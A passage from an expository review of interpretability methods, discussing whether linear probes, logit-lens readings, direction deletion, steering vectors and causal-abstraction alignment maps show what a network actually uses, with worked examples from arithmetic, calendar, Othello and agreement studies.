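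The result resembles the division of labour in a reservoir computer, except that here both parts were trained together. A nonlinear readout can finish a computation that the layers before it leave incomplete. An ordinary output matrix is linear, so if a model with one answers correctly, the answer must already be linearly decodable from the last hidden state (after the final rescaling). A successful linear probe for that answer at the last layer therefore adds no information beyond the model's output.

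### Removing what the output layer reads

A probe may also succeed because of information that the output layer cannot read. To study this information separately, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, remove the part of the hidden state that the output layer reads:

P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W

h⊥ = (I − P) h

W is the output layer's matrix, and ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse. P keeps only the part of the state that affects the output, and h⊥ is the state with that part subtracted, so W h⊥ = 0. For example, if the only output is the sum of the first two numbers in the state, the state (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, −1, 5), whose first two numbers sum to 0.

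Their probes, unusually, involve almost no fitting. They drew 256 random directions before training the network and kept them fixed throughout, so a direction can become a better predictor of some quantity only if the hidden states change. The quantity here was the error the finished network would make on each example.

In the remaining part of the state, with its length also held constant, training raised the average R² of a single direction from 0.017 to 0.052 for a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces, and from 0.001 to 0.010 for one that fills in the missing centre of a photograph. The average stayed at about 0 for a network that classifies photographs. These values are small, as one would expect from random directions, but in two of the three tasks training made task-related changes to parts of the state that the output layer cannot read.

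Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also fitted ordinary ridge probes to the complete states. For the classifier, R² rose from 0.005 to 0.189 during training, while random directions in the complete states stayed near 0. Fitting therefore makes a large difference, but this doesn't show that the probe constructed the quantity, because a random direction will usually miss information that lies along a specific direction. They did not fit a ridge probe to the reduced states, so we don't know how much of the 0.189 depends on the part of the state that the classifier's output layer reads.

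The method can't be used unchanged on language models. The output of a matrix with 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns normally depends to some degree on every direction of the hidden state, so removing every direction that affects it would leave nothing. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) instead examines the directions that affect the output least, those with the smallest 5% of the matrix's singular values. These directions have little effect on what the logit lens shows.

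Even these directions may affect what the network computes. At the last layer, adding a vector δ to the state that enters the output matrix W_U changes the scores by exactly W_U δ, so a weakly read δ has little effect. If δ is added at an earlier layer, later layers can use it before it reaches the output matrix. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes a related point: a direction can play a real part in the network's internal computation and leave almost no trace in the output. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that removing a weakly read direction near the end of Gemma 2 2B noticeably changed how certain the model's predictions were. That direction probably acts through the final rescaling, because a large value in one direction shrinks everything else in the state.

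## Does the network use what the probe reads?

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers change its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Two papers from 2021 helped to establish that probing alone cannot answer this question. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on tasks for which a grammatical property, such as tense, was irrelevant, and found that probes could still decode the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased properties from a language model's hidden states and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much erasing that property harmed the model's word prediction.

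Later experiments have found that some networks use what a probe reads and others don't. Many of these experiments rely on a trained probe or map to decide what to change, so part of the result may again come from the component the researcher trained.

### Finding a digit in another base

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N up to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the right. The answer is

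⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, B^D is 49 and N/B^D is about 10.2. This rounds down to 10, and the remainder is 3. (In base 7, 500 is 1313.) Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that were absent from their training data.

The formula suggests a series of steps, and linear probes seemed to find them. They decoded B^D and N/B^D best at the token that gives D, and the answer best at the output positions, near the last layer. The table compares the probes' R² with that of a linear regression on N, B and D themselves.

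| Quantity | Probe | Raw inputs | Largest share of the gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98.0% |
| N/B^D | 0.96 | 0.50 | 32.8% |
| The answer | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89.1% |

The last column compares the trained networks with untrained copies. It gives the share of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect 1 that training closed, at the layer where this share was largest. For N/B^D, training closed only about a third of the gap, so an untrained R² of 0.90, for example, would have risen to about 0.93. Much of what the probes found was therefore decodable before training. This may be partly because the probing data contained only about ten bases, so B and D occurred in a few dozen combinations, which 384 random features can probably tell apart.

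Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the D token. Attention uses two vectors computed from a token's hidden state: a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value, which attention copies. They ran the network on one prompt, the source, but replaced the D token's keys and values with those from another prompt, the donor. They did this at every layer, but only for attention from the output positions.

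With the example above as the source, the source's answer is 3. A donor with N = 600 has the answer 5, one with B = 8 has the answer 7, and one with D = 1 has the answer 1. If the output positions were reading N/B^D from the D token, all three donors should change the network's answer. In the experiment, donors that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer. When the donor differed only in D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time and never the source's.

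This evidence is unusually clean because the swap involved no trained probe and replaced everything the output positions received from the D token. It would therefore have detected the use of a quotient stored there, whether or not it was encoded linearly. N and B also come before D in these prompts, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the D token is the only place before the output positions where the network could have combined all three numbers. The probes decoded N/B^D there, but the network did not use it to answer.

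The timing fits this account. When Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from attending to the D token in layers 2 to 9, accuracy was still 91%. Blocking layer 1 as well reduced it to 35%. Layer 1 reads layer 0's output at the D token, so the most important transfer from D came before the quotient was easiest to decode. A search for the connections the network needs also found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which met only at the output positions. The reduced network kept about 28% of the possible connections between positions and still answered 93.4% of the questions correctly.

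Darade and Thorat shuffled the order of N, B and D in the training prompts, which may have favoured this solution. Whenever D came before N or B, its token could not hold the quotient, so a method that relied on reading the quotient from that token would have failed on two thirds of the prompts. A network trained with D always last might work differently.

Darade and Thorat limit their claim to the one route they tested in one arithmetic task. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the network may still calculate a quotient there. Their explanation for the unused quotient at the D token is that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that are useful at the output may also run where nothing uses the result.

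### Probe directions and causal directions

A calendar task gave a similar contrast in a pretrained language model. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between March 15 and June 22. It answered 42% of them correctly. At layer 1, a linear probe recovered the day of the year, expressed as a point on a circle, with an R² of 0.981. They then deleted the probe's directions from the hidden state. To delete a direction w of length 1, one subtracts the state's component along it:

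h′ = h − (w·h) w

Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as when they deleted random directions. They then used training to search for the directions whose deletion lowers accuracy the most. Deleting the four directions they found reduced accuracy to 0%.

The probe's directions and the damaging ones were 88° apart on average, about as far apart as chance would predict, since two random planes in 2,304 dimensions are about 88.3° apart. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads a direction the model doesn't compute with. They found similar angles for single-digit addition and for distances on a number line.

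The result shows that the model could do without those particular directions. It does not show that the model ignored the dates, since nobody can calculate the days between two dates without using them. The large angle doesn't show it either, as a small example makes clear. Suppose the hidden state is

(q + 10n, n)

where q is the quantity of interest and n is unrelated variation of about the same size. A probe recovers q exactly with the weights (1, −10), because the two n terms cancel. Suppose the next layer uses the same weights. Deleting the probe's direction makes that layer read 0 instead of q. Deleting the first number makes it read −10n, which is a much larger error. The two deleted directions are 84° apart, and the more damaging one is not the one the network reads. A search for maximum damage can therefore miss the direction that the network and the probe share.

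The search seems to have done more than remove information about dates. Deleting the four directions raised the loss on the correct answer by 69 nats (units like bits, but based on natural logarithms). A model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of only about 12 nats, so the deletion must have made the model confidently wrong. Some of the features most closely aligned with these directions responded to forms of the verb "to be", and suppressing one of them made the generated text less coherent. But the damage was fairly specific, since accuracy on duration questions fell 12.6 times as much as on other prompts.

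The example also shows why a direction that is good for reading can be bad for steering (adding a vector to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour). A change in q affects only the first number, but a push along the probe's weights mostly changes the second. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the general point that a probe's weights do not point in the direction along which two classes differ. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers made steering much more effective and left detection largely intact. Many sets of weights can apparently read a concept about equally well, but only some of them are useful for changing behaviour.

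*Shape Happens*, which also studied reasoning about time, found nearly the opposite of what Fadnavis and colleagues found. Adding noise to a subspace fitted to concepts such as months and seasons reduced accuracy from 81% to 45%, while the same noise in a random subspace changed accuracy by about half a percentage point. The two studies found their subspaces in different ways, and adding noise is a harsher test than deletion because it supplies wrong values. Still, the small effect of noise in the random subspace suggests that the model was using the fitted one.

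### Why deleting one direction is a weak test

Deleting the direction a probe reads may not show whether a network needs a quantity, because the network may hold that quantity in several places. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example in which the hidden state is (y, y) and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number. If the later layers use the first number, behaviour collapses even though y is still available. If they use the second, behaviour doesn't change even though the network depends on y.

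This happened in trained networks too. In a transformer that tracks how many brackets are open, the original probe scored 1.000, and so did a new probe trained after the original's direction was deleted. In a parity network built on Mamba, a modern recurrent architecture, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. Deleting the bracket probe's direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by almost a third, even though the new probe could still read the bracket count perfectly.

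Amnesic probing addresses this problem. Researchers train a probe, delete its direction from the network's activations, and train another probe on what remains, repeating this until no linear probe does better than chance. They then delete all these directions while the network runs and compare the damage with that caused by deleting the same number of random directions.

For parity and reorderings of three objects, deleting a single direction had removed 0% to 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletion removed less than 4%. *Refit the Probe* concludes that the networks depended on the representations that had seemed unnecessary.

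That conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because most of these tests were on the last of four layers and probed for the network's own answer. The output layer is a linear readout, so it should fail almost automatically once no linear probe can recover the answer. The bracket task is a better test because the transformer had three more layers after the deletion. Deleting 32 directions from its first layer eliminated 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions.

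Repeated deletion can also do more than erase information. In one type of parity network, an LSTM, it removed about 96% of the accuracy above chance, but a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy, so missing information can't explain that loss. The output layer was still applying its old weights to a state that had lost many of the directions it relied on, whereas the new probe could adapt to the changed state.

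The reverse happened in one Mamba network, which performed as well as before after 23 directions were deleted, even though a new probe could decode parity with only 51.4% accuracy. The network must have used a trace of parity that the probes missed, perhaps one that was very weak or nonlinear. Repeated deletion doesn't rule out either possibility. Deletion was also incomplete in larger pretrained models, where only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe's accuracy to chance before reaching the study's limit of 256 directions.

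These results weaken the negative finding about dates. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried two established erasure methods with four directions and saw no drop in accuracy, but erasing only four of 2,304 directions may well have left the dates readable in other ways. Darade and Thorat's swap avoids this problem because it replaced the complete input from one token instead of a direction found with a probe.

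### Othello and other positive cases

The best-known case in which changing what a probe reads also changed a network's behaviour involves the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2023) trained a GPT-style network on lists of moves without showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could recover the contents of each square from the hidden states, while linear probes did much worse. When Li and colleagues edited the hidden states so that the probes read a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board.

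*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions this network as a possible example of a nonlinear representation, but also cites a reply by Nanda and colleagues. They found that linear probes work well when each piece is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The players normally alternate, so a piece's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the piece belongs to that player. If both are coded as +1 or −1, the colour is their product, which a linear readout cannot compute. Nanda and colleagues then changed the network's moves by pushing the hidden state along the probe's directions.

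The Othello edits are strong evidence because the probes learned only what was on each square. They had no information about which moves would be legal after an edit, so the network's later layers must have computed those moves from the altered board. If a probe had constructed the board itself from unrelated information, edits along its directions would be unlikely to change the network's predictions to match the altered board.

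Similar tests on language models have produced smaller effects. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting the direction of a probe for truth changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for deleting a small set of random features. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a direction associated with correct answers changed accuracy by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative push and the strongest positive one. Steering along random or perpendicular directions changed it by less than one point. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues fitted linear subspaces to numerical facts such as birth years. Altering hidden states within those subspaces changed a model's answers about which of two people was born first.

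The random controls matter because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. The effects are specific to the fitted directions, so the models probably use something that lies at least partly along them. However, in the truth experiment, deleting the direction did not change the model's responses to most statements, so its behaviour did not depend on that direction alone.

### Steering without decoding

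Researchers can sometimes steer a model towards an answer that they cannot decode from it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on six language models with 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states for prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding this difference, called a function vector, to the hidden state often made the model perform the task without examples.

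Nadaf also applied the logit lens, the model's own output matrix, to each layer of the unsteered model. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens did not recover the answer at any layer. Both thresholds were low. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens counted as successful if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring in more than 10% of cases. In the most striking case, a vector added at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave 88.0% accuracy on capitals, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

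The answer's absence from the unsteered model is not very surprising. A function vector seems to work like an instruction to name the capital, which the later layers then have to find. The vector does not need to contain "Paris", and neither does the hidden state before the vector is added. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the function vectors themselves, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated to any correct answer.

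The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the logit lens had to identify the answer's first token as the very next token. This difference is a likely reason why the lens score for capitals never exceeded 7.8% in steered runs, even at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own next-token scores and so should detect an answer the model is about to give.

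"Not decodable" here also does not mean that an ordinary trained linear probe failed, because Nadaf did not try one. He tried a version of the tuned lens that can only rescale and shift each unit separately, and it made little difference. He then trained a nonlinear probe, which recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. For the first letter of a word in one Gemma model, the correct letter was among the top ten for 8.1% of words with the logit lens and 91.2% with the nonlinear probe. A control probe trained on shuffled labels reached 34.6%, so memorising common answers explains only part of the improvement. None of the methods he tried recovered the answer in the other five cases.

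Steering can also fail where a probe succeeds. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, but 29 ways of steering the model produced almost no improvement.

The failure of steering is only weak evidence about whether the model uses the signal. The probe had found only a weak signal, since always choosing the more common type of error would have been 66.7% accurate. A sign that an answer is wrong also doesn't identify the right answer. Erasing the signal reduced the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while random erasures had almost no effect, so the model may have been using it for something.

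A probe's score may indicate whether an intervention is likely to work. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions linked to abandoning an answer in three models, where the probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Deleting the direction changed behaviour only in the model with the best probe, where it reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The weakest probe was still significantly better than chance, so statistical significance is not enough to show that a direction affects behaviour. Three models are too few to establish what score would be enough.

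### Can an alignment map do the computation?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They test it using causal abstraction, matching parts of the hidden state to the algorithm's variables and checking whether changing each part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, in that order, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm could record whether the giver was named first or second, then output the name in the other position. If we replace the recorded value with one from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

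To make the same swap in a network, one needs to know which part of the hidden state corresponds to the variable. Researchers learn this with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses the hidden state in new coordinates. They take the states of the two sentences, exchange the coordinates assigned to the variable, and convert the result back:

h* = φ⁻¹(the base state's coordinates, with the variable's coordinates from the source)

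The network then continues from h*. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Distributed alignment search, the standard way to find φ, trains the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's, while keeping the network frozen.

An alignment map learns directly from the behaviour that the intervention is supposed to produce, whereas the Othello probes learned only to predict the board state. The map can therefore learn to do part of the computation itself, as a readout can.

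*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ may be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The important conditions are that different inputs give different hidden states and that each possible output has a hidden state that produces it. The first gives φ enough information to compute the algorithm's variable. The second ensures that φ can always convert the swapped coordinates into a state that makes the network give the required answer.

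They then showed that training can find such maps. In Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, a flexible nonlinear map reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the task with the two names, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task at all. In another experiment, where the task was to compare pairs of inputs, nonlinear maps exceeded 80% accuracy on small networks with random weights.

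A nonlinear map on a random network resembles a reservoir computer with a powerful readout. The random network keeps the names and their order in scrambled form, and the map learns to extract the order and produce a state that makes the network output the right name. The intervention does change the output, but the match with the algorithm comes from the map.

One reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, the largest Pythia model came close to a perfect score only after full training. Its score with these maps rose roughly in step with its accuracy on the task. At least in this case, restricted maps can distinguish a network that learned the task from one that did not. An untrained copy of the network also makes a good control.

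The restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small recurrent networks for which this is false, but as of 2025 it reports no known example of a nonlinearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If a linear map fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the network may have stored the variable nonlinearly, or the map may have constructed it. This happened at the third layer of the networks that compare pairs, where linear maps did much worse than in earlier layers and nonlinear maps were almost perfect.

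Linear maps can also create a false match, by connecting a direction that only reflects the input to another that only affects the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model with an extra unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject and that no later layer reads. Let g be this unit, with the value +1 for "woman" and −1 for "man". Let n be the direction that controls the verb, so that the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. For a singular subject, let n be −0.5. An alignment map can use the coordinates

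u = (g + n)/√2

v = (g − n)/√2

and treat u as the variable. Now take the sentence about the man and replace its u with the value from the sentence about the woman.

| State | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Woman | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with the woman's u | 0 | +0.5 | are |

In the model, the subject's gender has no effect on the verb. The swap still changes whether the verb is singular or plural, as if gender controlled it, because the map combines g and n into one coordinate. The 2026 paper reports such features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

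Checking the model's normal behaviour could reveal the mistake in this example, because the model writes "is" for both the man and the woman. That check would not help if the proposed algorithm gave the same answers as the model normally does, just as different methods of addition give the same sums. Changing the two directions separately would then be more useful. If the direction that varies with the input has no effect by itself, and the direction that affects the output does not normally vary with that input, the map has probably joined two unrelated parts of the state.

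Another reply is to use a harder test, on behaviour that played no part in training the map, such as the legal moves after an edit to an Othello board. An ordinary split between training and test examples is not enough, because the perfect scores on random networks already came from held-out data. A map can learn a general rule for producing the required behaviour, just as a probe can learn a rule for constructing its label.
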